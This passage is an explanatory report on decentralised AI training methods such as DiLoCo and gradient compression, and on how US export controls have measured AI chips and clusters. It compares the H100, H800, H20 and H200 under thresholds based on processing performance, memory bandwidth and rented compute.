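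Sites can send fewer than 4 bits per value if they keep track of what they leave out. SparseLoCo, the method Covenant AI used for its Covenant-72B model, divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest differences in each block. Each difference takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072 at full precision, a 146-fold reduction. The site stores what it did not send and adds most of it to the next round's differences, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent.

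### Runs over real internet links

| Run | Weights | Chips | Updates between exchanges | Compression | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | up to 112 H100s at 14 sites | 100 | 8 bits | 82% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | about 160 B200s at up to 20 sites | 30 | 146-fold | 94.5% |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that INTELLECT-1's sites computed for about 38 minutes and then spent 8.3 minutes synchronising, while Covenant-72B's sites computed for 20 minutes and synchronised in 70 seconds, although the model was seven times larger.

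Anyone with enough hardware could join the Covenant run. Participants uploaded their updates to online storage, and a validator tested each one on small samples of data to see whether it improved the model before choosing which to include. On average, 17 sites contributed to each round. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against Llama's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, since the data and training recipes differed. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so matching it is a modest achievement by 2026 standards.

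The reported connection speeds are hard to reconcile with the 70-second synchronisation time. Lidin and colleagues assume that each site has at most 110 Mbit/s up and 500 Mbit/s down. Each site sends one weight in 64, at 14 bits each, so it has to upload about 2 GB per round, which would take 143 seconds. Downloading the same amount from each of the 19 other sites would take ten minutes. Synchronising in 70 seconds implies download speeds of several Gbit/s, which data centres have but most homes don't.

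Time spent computing also differs from utilisation. At 30 batches of 192 sequences per round, 20 sites processed about 186,000 tokens a second, or roughly 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s at six FLOP per parameter per token. Each B200 therefore averaged about 500 TFLOP/s, a fifth of its 16-bit peak. The organisers fixed the computing period at 20 minutes, so faster sites may have had time to spare.

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo lets sites run at different speeds without waiting for one another. At each step, a central program on ordinary processors collects one of 24 fragments from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for stragglers, and sends the merged fragment back. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model of 12 billion weights across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. The team calls this comparison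 "somewhat contrived" because a large project would reserve extra bandwidth for a conventional run, and none was reserved here.

The simulations of hardware failure matter less to a compute-constrained actor, because a developer with a few thousand chips has far fewer failures than the simulated system of 1.2 million. If each chip fails once a year, that system would do useful work 88% of the time with eight decoupled sites, compared with 58% for data parallelism that can drop failed chips.

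Mixing chips is more useful to such a developer. The team combined two generations of Google's TPUs. The slowest sites ran 18% behind the fastest, and the team added a further 10% of artificial variation. The resulting model matched one from a run in which all sites waited for the slowest. A firm with H800s in one city and Ascends in another would like to do the same, but its speed gap could be much wider than any the team tried.

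### Large data centres on private fibre

A company that owns its data centres can install faster links, and then it may not need DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a plan for a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fibre. The sites would use plain data parallelism.

The example model has 72 trillion weights and takes 5 × 10^28 FLOP to train, about 100 times as much compute as Grok 4. If each update uses 1.1 billion tokens and training must finish in 100 days, each update can take 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the sites to exchange gradients, so that the exchange lengthens training by at most 5%. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Sending 72 trillion 16-bit gradients in the remaining time requires a link of about 6 million Gbit/s between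 neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic.

Connecting the data centres with fibre would cost about $410 million, including switches, compared with about $90 billion for the data centres themselves, excluding chips. Most of the connection cost is digging, at about $53,000 per kilometre.

The same method would have worked for a much smaller developer. Each half of the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3 held a copy of the model. If the halves had been in different cities, each would have had to send the other 10.7 trillion bits per update. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, one pair of fibres carries 51 trillion bits a second, so the exchange would have added about 0.2 seconds to a 20-second step. All the mixture-of-experts traffic would have stayed inside each site.

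That matters in China, where chips are scarce and spread across many sites. *Ban the H20* (Somala) cites an Alibaba Cloud researcher's observation that many supposed clusters of 10,000 GPUs are really separate groups in different places. Private fibre could join such groups if each is large enough to hold a whole copy of the model and train it at a useful speed. Permits and engineering are still a burden, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses until they need more power than one site can supply.

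### Many small sites on the public internet

Volunteers and small firms cannot lay fibre between their sites, so they depend on DiLoCo and compression. In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that these methods probably make very large runs technically feasible over the internet, but that the organisers of such runs are unlikely to gather enough chips to match the leading laboratories this decade.

Epoch AI's case for feasibility starts from INTELLECT-1, which used only two of the available methods. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers and sending a quarter of the values would allow a model eight times larger over the same links, which would take about 64 times as much arithmetic to train. Exchanging data during computation would perhaps double the model size again. Epoch AI warns that developers have not tested many of these methods at scale or together, and the diverging runs in *Factored Gossip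 DiLoCo* are a reason to take that warning seriously.

The shortage of chips is easier to measure. The largest internet training runs Epoch AI found used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used in the largest data centre runs. Epoch AI estimated the throughput of the biggest active network, Covenant AI's Templar, at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 1/300 of a leading data centre's. Lidin and colleagues' published throughput for Covenant-72B is about a tenth of the Templar estimate, so the gap may be a factor of thousands.

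Training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading laboratories. If both rates held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will hold, and uses other volunteer networks to estimate a ceiling. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and that sum would buy a one-gigawatt AI data centre. These comparisons suggest that networks could grow to 30 to 3,000 times their 2025 size.

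Memory requirements also exclude small participants, because every site in DiLoCo holds the whole model. At 16 bytes per weight, Covenant-72B's training state is 1.15 TB, which helps explain why each participant needed at least eight B200s. A V3-sized model would need about 100 H100s at every site, not counting any extra data DiLoCo needs.

Pipeline parallelism gives each participant only a few layers, so none has to hold the whole model. The company Pluralis Research compresses the activations that pass between participants by up to 100-fold and has trained a model of 8 billion weights this way. But activations have to cross the links at every update, so the sites cannot run many updates between exchanges as they do in DiLoCo. Larger models are easier to split this way because doubling a model's width doubles the activations per token but quadruples the arithmetic.

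### Why reinforcement learning needs less from the network

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to each problem, a program scores them, and a weight update makes the better answers more likely. Writing the answers and updating the weights have very different hardware requirements.

A model generates text one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads all the weights the model uses, along with a cache of data about every earlier token in that answer. In training, each reading of the weights serves hundreds or thousands of tokens, but during generation it serves only one token per answer. A chip can generate several answers at once to share each reading, but every answer needs its own cache, and the chip's memory limits how many caches fit. Somala puts typical utilisation at about 10% while generating text and 30-50% in training.

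Servers can write separate answers without exchanging data, so they need no fast links to one another. Each finished answer they send back is small, about 40 KB for 10,000 tokens. The only large transfer is the new weights they receive after each update. For a model with 32 billion weights at 16 bits, that is 64 GB, which takes eight and a half minutes to send over a 1 Gbit/s line and more than two hours at 60 Mbit/s.

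If every server waited for the new weights, most of them would be idle for much of the run. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by letting servers continue with the old weights while the new ones arrive. The answers then come from a model that is usually two to five updates out of date. The training servers have to process the answers again with the current weights, which adds some computation.

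Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, which started from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion weights. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes on the internet helped write answers. The developers threw away groups of answers that gave no training signal, since the update depends only on differences in score between answers to the same problem. The nodes writing answers used four times as much compute as the ones updating the model. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting, so the evidence for the method on the open internet still comes from a model of modest size.

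How much this helps a compute-constrained actor depends on how much of its compute goes to reinforcement learning. For V3, the stages after pre-training took under 5% of the GPU-hours, but reinforcement learning has become much more prominent since then. In its 10-gigawatt study, Epoch AI expected much of such a cluster's compute to go to generating answers and synthetic training data, though it gave no share.

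### What the H20 does well and badly

The H20 is slower at arithmetic than the H100 but has about 20% more memory and memory bandwidth. Somala and the American think tank IFP both describe it as about 20% faster at running models. Both were arguing for a ban on its sale to China, but the figure is plausible because it almost exactly matches the H20's advantage in memory bandwidth. It should hold when memory bandwidth is the only limit.

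Suppose a dense model has 32 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, so one copy takes up 64 GB of a single chip's memory. The rest of the memory holds the caches. To add one token to every answer, the chip reads the weights and all the caches once. The training row is based on an assumed 40% utilisation.

| Tokens per second per chip | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing answers, 1 GB of cache each | 670 | 1,330 |
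| Writing answers, 0.1 GB of cache each | 6,700 | 2,300 |
| Updating the weights | 2,060 | 310 |

When each answer needs a large cache, the H20 fits 32 answers in memory and the H100 only 16. Both chips take about 24 milliseconds to read their memory, so the H20 generates text twice as fast. The H100's arithmetic takes one of those milliseconds, and its arithmetic units are idle for the rest. With caches a tenth of the size, the H20 could hold 320 answers, but its arithmetic would take 138 milliseconds, and the H100 is almost three times as fast. The two chips are equally fast when the cache is about 0.3 GB per answer.

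The H20 is therefore best suited to generating long answers, and it pairs well with a faster chip. In the first row's conditions, one H100 updating the weights could train on everything that 1.5 H20s generate, an output that would otherwise take three H100s. To generate tokens and then train on them, a developer with only H20s would need about twice as many chips as one with only H100s. That would fall to about 1.4 times as many if the developer discarded half of the answers before training, as INTELLECT-2's developers did with some of theirs. In pre-training, it would need nearly seven times as many.

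The H20's larger memory is another advantage for large models. V3's weights take up 671 GB at 8 bits, so they fit in a server of eight H20s (768 GB) but not in one of eight H100s (640 GB). The H20 also has the H100's full NVLink bandwidth, so tokens can move between experts at full speed within the server.

Somala cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia produced over a million H20s in 2024, most of them probably for China. A million H20s have the arithmetic speed of 150,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of 1.2 million H100s.

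The H20 is slow at tasks where a model processes many tokens at once, such as reading a prompt, because arithmetic speed becomes the limit. At peak speed, the example model would take 43 seconds to read 100,000 tokens on an H20 and 6.5 seconds on an H100. This would slow agents that read long documents or program output between short replies more than models that reason at length.

Developers can pre-train on H20s if they have enough of them. IFP infers from Tencent's reports that the company may have used them for Hunyuan-Large, a model of about V3's size. The links could keep up with such slow chips, but few developers would buy so many H20s if they could get faster chips.

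Better software may also reduce the H20's lead in writing answers. Somala points out that DeepSeek's compressed form of attention cuts the cache by over 90%, which moves short and medium-length work back towards chips with fast arithmetic. DeepSeek has since gone further with V4.1-Flash, which permanently keeps less than 0.1 GB in HBM for an answer of 100,000 tokens.

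## What have governments measured when they control AI chips and clusters?

Nvidia gave the H800 slow links and the H20 slow arithmetic so that each chip would fall just outside an American export rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues those rules for the US Commerce Department, has changed what it measures several times since 2022. It started with arithmetic speed and link speed, moved to arithmetic speed per unit of chip area, and then added limits on memory. Since November 2026 it has also counted the computing power that data centres rent out. The European Union and California instead measure the total arithmetic used to train a model.

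Sellers have to apply for a licence to export a chip above an American threshold. For most of this period, the bureau reviewed applications for China under a "presumption of denial", so sellers could rarely expect to get one.

### October 2022: arithmetic speed and link speed

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), aimed to limit China's use of AI and supercomputers in weapons design, military planning and surveillance. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

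- Its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, was at least 4,800.
- Its links could carry at least 600 GB/s in total.

The speed condition uses a measure that the bureau later named Total Processing Performance (TPP). A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits or 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. The seller must use the highest speed the manufacturer advertises for ordinary matrices. Nvidia also advertises higher speeds for matrices with many zeros, but those don't count.

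The link total covered both directions of every input and output except connections to volatile memory such as HBM, so memory bandwidth was not part of the rule.

The A100, which Nvidia had sold since 2020, narrowly met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and 600 GB/s over NVLink. The rule covered only chips that met both, so Nvidia kept computing performance the same and cut NVLink to 400 GB/s, turning the A100 into the A800 and the H100 into the H800. Cutting NVLink to just under 600 GB/s would not have been enough, because the H800's PCIe connection to the rest of the server adds about 128 GB/s. The H800's links total about 528 GB/s, compared with 1,028 GB/s for the H100.

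The H800's TPP of 15,824 was more than three times the limit, yet Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence until the next rule took effect. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

### October 2023: arithmetic speed per area of silicon

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link condition because the bureau had learned that some chips outside the 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". A high TPP was now enough to require a licence, so the A800 and H800 lost their exemption.

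The bureau also defined the calculation more precisely, because companies had complained that there were several ways to do it:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length)

The bit length is that of the longest number going into the multiplication.

The H20 does 74 trillion multiply-accumulates a second at 16 bits, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368. At 8 bits it does 148 trillion, which gives the same TPP.

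A second measure applies to chips with a moderate TPP:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres

Only dies made with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area, so a manufacturer cannot lower the density by adding a cheap die from an older production process. The H20 has the same 814 square millimetre die as the H100, so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9, compared with 19.4 for the H100.

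For data-centre chips going to China, the two measures combined as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | notice to the bureau |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | notice to the bureau |
| anything else | | none under this rule |

Where the rule required notice, the bureau had 25 days to decide whether the sale could go ahead without a licence.

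The Bureau of Industry and Security added performance density to stop buyers from matching a restricted chip with a larger number of small ones. If a manufacturer cut the A100's design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, well under 4,800. But each would also have a third of the A100's die area of 826 square millimetres, so its performance density would still be about 6.0, the same as the whole chip's, and it would still need a licence.

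A manufacturer can lower the density only by using more silicon for the same performance, which makes each FLOP/s more expensive. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need about 3,000 square millimetres of silicon to bring its density below 1.6, or at least four of the largest dies that current machines can print. The practical ceiling for unrestricted sales was therefore a TPP of 2,400.

The H20 is 32 points below that ceiling. Nvidia also designed two smaller chips for China, each just under a different threshold in the table. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of about 3.1, and the L2 has a TPP of 1,544, low enough that its density doesn't matter.

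Chips not designed or marketed for data centres needed a licence or notice only if their TPP was 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia made a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

With no limit on links or memory bandwidth, Nvidia did not have to slow either on the H20.

### December 2024 and April 2025: memory bandwidth

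The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted HBM itself. The measure is

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the memory in GB/s ÷ area of its package or stack in square millimetres

HBM above 2 GB/s per square millimetre needs a licence. A stack of HBM3, the generation on the H100, delivers up to 819 GB/s from roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 7 GB/s per square millimetre. Even the HBM2 stacks of 2016, with 256 GB/s from about 92 square millimetres, reach 2.8. The limit therefore covers essentially all HBM. As with performance density, a manufacturer can't avoid it by selling smaller pieces.

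The export control on HBM does not apply to stacks that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor. Huawei could no longer legally buy HBM stacks for its Ascend chips, but Nvidia could still sell China the H20 with 96 GB of HBM attached.

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed an export licence, as did any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government published no rule and gave no figures in GB/s, so other companies had only the H20's specifications as a guide, which were 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD's MI308, another chip designed for China, also needed a licence.

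Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold H20s and purchase commitments. The government changed course that summer and agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue.

### January 2026: upper limits for case-by-case review

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) left the licence requirement in place but changed how officials treat applications for China. They now review an application case by case, instead of presuming that they will refuse it, if the chip has:

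- a TPP below 21,000
- a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s

Total DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from all its memory, whether HBM in the same package or ordinary memory chips outside it. If the chip reaches some of that memory over its links, the exporter must count that bandwidth as either DRAM bandwidth or link bandwidth.

The bureau names the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X is close to both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 exceeds both limits.

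This rule sets no limit on link bandwidth, which was one of the two measures in the 2022 test. The exporter only has to report it, along with the amount of memory in the package and the chip's peak power use. An independent American laboratory has to check a sample from each shipment against the specifications in the application.

The table applies the published tests to the Nvidia chips discussed so far. Link totals add PCIe to NVLink, as the 2022 rule required.

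| Chip | TPP | All links, both ways (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence under 2022 test? | Licence under 2023 test? | Below both 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 | 2,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 464 | 2,000 | no | yes | yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 1,028 | 3,350 | yes | yes | yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 528 | 3,350 | no | yes | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 1,028 | 4,000 | no | no | yes |
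| H200 | 15,824 | 1,028 | 4,800 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rubin | 140,000 | over 3,000 | 19,200 | yes | yes | no |

Even for a chip below both limits, the exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders and that the total TPP of that product shipped to China will be at most 50% of the total shipped to American customers. On a plain reading, the 50% condition rules out a chip made only for China, since its American sales are zero. This removes much of the reason to design chips around the bureau's thresholds, a practice the bureau had spent three years reacting to.

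The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The bureau still presumes it will refuse shipments to China from other countries and sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies.

### Counting whole clusters

A limit on each chip does not limit how many chips a buyer can connect, so governments have also written tests for clusters. The 2022 rule defined a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaFLOP/s at 64 bits, or 200 petaFLOP/s at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) (quoted in KPMG, 2022). Reaching the 32-bit threshold would take roughly 3,000 H100s. Exporters needed a licence to send certain items to a Chinese supercomputer that met this definition, even if the items needed none on their own.

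President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 contained a different test. Companies had to tell the government about any cluster that:

- had a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations a second for training AI
- sat in a single data centre
- was connected by networking of more than 100 Gbit/s

Reaching 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision takes about 101,000 H100s, roughly 50 times as many GPUs as DeepSeek used to train V3. The order did not specify a bit length, and at 8 bits about half as many H100s would have been enough. The network condition was much easier to meet, since 100 Gbit/s (12.5 GB/s) is a quarter of the speed of one InfiniBand card in DeepSeek's servers. The order used network speed to identify which machines belonged to the same cluster, whereas the 2022 export rule had used link speed to decide which chips to restrict.

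In September 2024 the bureau proposed detailed reporting rules that would have raised the network figure to 300 Gbit/s. They never took effect because President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

A week before that, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had extended licensing to most of the world and set limits in aggregate TPP, the total TPP of all the chips involved. Most countries could receive 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Under an exception for small orders, exporters had to notify the bureau of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) or more, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, but it used aggregate TPP again the following year.

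### November 2026: computing power rented abroad

The 2023 rule required licences for chips going to Chinese companies' operations in other countries, and guidance from May 2026 confirmed that this still applied (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026). But a Chinese company could rent the same chips from someone else's data centre, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

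The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of that gap on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives a "significant volume" of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The official text covers data centres "wherever located", although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restriction as covering data centres in the embargoed countries.

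The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the bureau's threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, measured at one data centre or across linked ones. Data centres are linked if their operator networks them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The total includes chips that meet the 2023 thresholds and computers containing them, but not HBM sold separately.

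The number of chips that fit under 12,000,000 TPP depends heavily on the chip:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips without passing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 or H800 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | about 40,000 | about 300 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 85 |

DeepSeek's V3 cluster had about 32.4 million TPP, so renting an equivalent cluster abroad would now require a licence. A company that rented 758 H100s for 90 days could do about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, a little over 60% of the compute used to pre-train V3. The rule doesn't limit how long the company could rent them.

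Counting across linked sites makes it harder to divide one large contract among several buildings. Sites that train together over private fibre would probably count as linked, but it is less clear whether DiLoCo sites, which synchronise far less often, would too. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how operators add up their sites as key points for companies to raise with the bureau.

Data centres also need a licence if they start serving such customers after the chips arrive. Those that were serving them before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. The requirement does not apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which the bureau considers less of a security threat.

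The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule also formally withdraws the January 2025 framework.

The threshold could still change, because the Bureau of Industry and Security is taking public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes (*China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

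### Limits on total training FLOP

All of these chip and cluster tests measure what hardware could do, mostly as a rate. Some laws count the FLOP that a developer actually uses to train a model, however fast or slow the chips are:

| Law | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | reports to the government on training, security and safety tests |
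| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | a presumption that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | transparency duties, with more for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |

In addition to pre-training, the EU counts compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, and California counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer can try to persuade the European Commission that a model above 10^25 FLOP does not pose a systemic risk.

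The two kinds of threshold also depend on measurements by different people. A chip seller can work out a TPP from a data sheet before the sale, but usually only the developer knows how many FLOP a training run took. The January 2025 framework used both kinds. It limited aggregate TPP and restricted exports of the weights of unpublished models trained on more than 10^26 operations. The November 2026 rule removed the restriction on weights.

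A cluster at the executive order's 10^20 FLOP/s would take 29 days to do 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training was below all three general thresholds. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 was almost exactly at the EU's threshold, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is far above all three.

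## What does a threshold set in FLOP/s alone miss?

Most of the American tests use TPP, which leaves out memory and interconnect, so groups of chips with the same total TPP can differ widely in what they can train or run. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power applies above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, a convenient size for comparing such groups.

### Four groups with the same TPP

Each group in the table has as many chips as fit under 12,000,000 TPP. All four have a peak speed of about 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits.

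| | 758 H100s | 758 H800s | 758 H200s | 5,067 H20s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (TB) | 61 | 61 | 107 | 486 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2,540 | 2,540 | 3,640 | 20,270 |
| NVLink, one way (TB/s) | 341 | 152 | 341 | 2,280 |

The H20s together have about eight times the memory and memory bandwidth of the H100s. The H800s differ from the H100s only in NVLink bandwidth. The H100 and H200 contain the same logic die, as the Institute for Progress (IFP) points out, so they have the same TPP, even though the H200 has more and faster memory.

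The H20 group has more memory but would need more power and more servers. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) lists the H20 at 350 watts and the H200 at 700, so the H20 group would draw about 1.8 megawatts and the H200 group about 0.5. The H20s would fill 634 eight-chip servers, compared with 95 for the H200s.

The size of a chip order depends on how it is measured. In April 2025, IFP wrote that Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, and called this over six times the size of Colossus, then the largest AI cluster, with 200,000 GPUs. That ratio compares chip counts. If all of Colossus's chips were H100s, the order was about equal to Colossus by TPP and about eight times as large by memory bandwidth.

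The November 2026 rule apparently doesn't count H20s at all, so the comparison at 12,000,000 TPP only illustrates the measure. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers chips and computers in the export categories 3A090 and 4A090, along with some related items. IFP placed the H20 in two less restricted categories, 3A991 and 4A994, and the chip's TPP and performance density are both below the 2023 thresholds. The government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 by letter in April 2025, but this did not change those thresholds. If so, a data centre outside China could rent a Chinese company any number of H20s without reaching 12,000,000 TPP, though this is an inference from the categories, and officials could read them differently.

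The gap fits poorly with the rule's purpose as the Bureau of Industry and Security describes it, which is to restrict computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models, because the H20 is best at running models.

### Overstating weak links, understating memory

A TPP threshold can overstate what chips with poor links can train, so that a seller or data centre needs a licence for hardware that is less useful than it looks. It can also understate what chips with plenty of memory can do, and a government then lets through hardware that it meant to control.

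The next table shows how much text each group could process, using the earlier example of a dense model with 32 billion weights at 16 bits and training at 40% utilisation. The last row is for a developer who generates long answers and trains on all of them.

| Million tokens per second, whole group | 758 H100s | 758 H200s | 5,067 H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Writing answers, 0.1 GB of cache each | 5.1 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
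| Writing answers, 1 GB of cache each | 0.5 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Writing long answers and training on them | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

TPP is a roughly accurate measure of the H20's usefulness for pre-training. The H20 is also less limited by its network links than the H100, because with a 50 GB/s network card it has to do only about 3,000 FLOP per byte to stay busy, compared with nearly 20,000 for an H100. The main drawbacks of using H20s are the extra servers, power use and failures.

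In pre-training, the error that matters is overstating a chip's performance. In the eight-way GPT-3 example, 758 H800s would do the work of about 580 H100s if chips cannot send data and calculate at the same time, and would match 758 H100s if the two overlap perfectly. A TPP threshold therefore overstates the H800 by at most about 30% in this example, although the error would be larger for narrower models.

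Slow networks between servers can make the error far larger. Suppose a data centre has 758 H100s in eight-chip servers, with one 10 Gbit/s connection per server. Each chip's share is about 0.16 GB/s. DeepSeek-V3's chips each sent up to 15 GB/s between servers, so this cluster would train V3 using DeepSeek's method at roughly a hundredth of the speed of a well-connected cluster with the same TPP. Models that fit in one server would still run at full speed.

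When developers serve models to users, TPP instead understates the H20's performance. The H20s generate long answers 13 times as fast as the H100s with the same TPP. They are only 2.3 times as fast when the caches are a tenth of the size, and DeepSeek's recent designs have shrunk caches further. TPP would understate the H20 much less if most developers adopted those designs.

Reinforcement learning falls between the two, because the developer has to generate answers with the model and then train it on them. The H20s do 3.3 times as much of this combined work as the H100s in the last row. A developer who discards many answers before training, or whose model writes longer ones, would gain more from the H20s.

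Policy analysts sometimes rank chips by processing speed without saying so. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) cite an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200, which is close to the ratio of their TPPs, 6.7. But in the long-answer example, one H200 generates text only twice as fast as one H20.

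### The case for a speed measure

Peak speed sets a ceiling on training compute that better memory or links cannot raise. At 16 bits, a cluster at the 12,000,000 TPP threshold could perform at most 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Training entirely at 8 bits would double that. A developer under the threshold would need 64% utilisation at 16 bits to match V3's pre-training compute in 90 days, well above the 39% that DeepSeek managed. Memory capacity sets no comparable ceiling, because a cluster that can hold a model can keep training it indefinitely.

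Speed is also easy to check. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a system for halting large training runs, with FLOP and FLOP/s as the triggers. They accept that memory traffic and links determine how much of a cluster's speed is usable, but would use them only for secondary checks or investigations because they are too complex and variable to be clear triggers. This objection is reasonable, since a chip has one peak speed at a given bit length, while the bandwidth it needs depends on the model and how the developer splits it.

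It is less clear how well speed alone has worked so far. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that technical thresholds are always imperfect but still feasible. They say the October 2023 rule appears to have covered the relevant chips, since smuggling replaced legal workarounds. Smuggling does suggest that buyers wanted chips the rule covered, but the rule also allowed sales of the H20, which Chinese firms were ordering in huge numbers. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, the same month the paper was published. The 2023 definition worked for pre-training chips but left out a chip that was better at generating long answers.

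How to measure speed is also open to dispute. In *Back to Bits*, Hawkins and Vuduc (2025) trace the measures used in US export controls since 1991. The first scaled speed by the bit length of the numbers, a 2006 replacement emphasised 64-bit arithmetic, and the 2022 rule returned to bit length. That rule at first used the bit length of the inputs or outputs, whichever was longer, but the Bureau of Industry and Security soon changed this to the inputs alone.

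The number of chips needed to meet the old supercomputer definition depends heavily on which 32-bit format is used. IFP calculates that about 2,700 H20s reach the definition's threshold of 200 petaFLOP/s at 32 bits, so the Chinese buyers would have had to spread their order over nearly 500 separate clusters to stay below it. This calculation uses Nvidia's speed for TF32, a shortened 32-bit format. At the H20's full 32-bit speed of 44 TFLOP/s, reaching the threshold would take about 4,500 chips. The gap is wider for the H100, at roughly 400 chips in TF32 and 3,000 at full precision.

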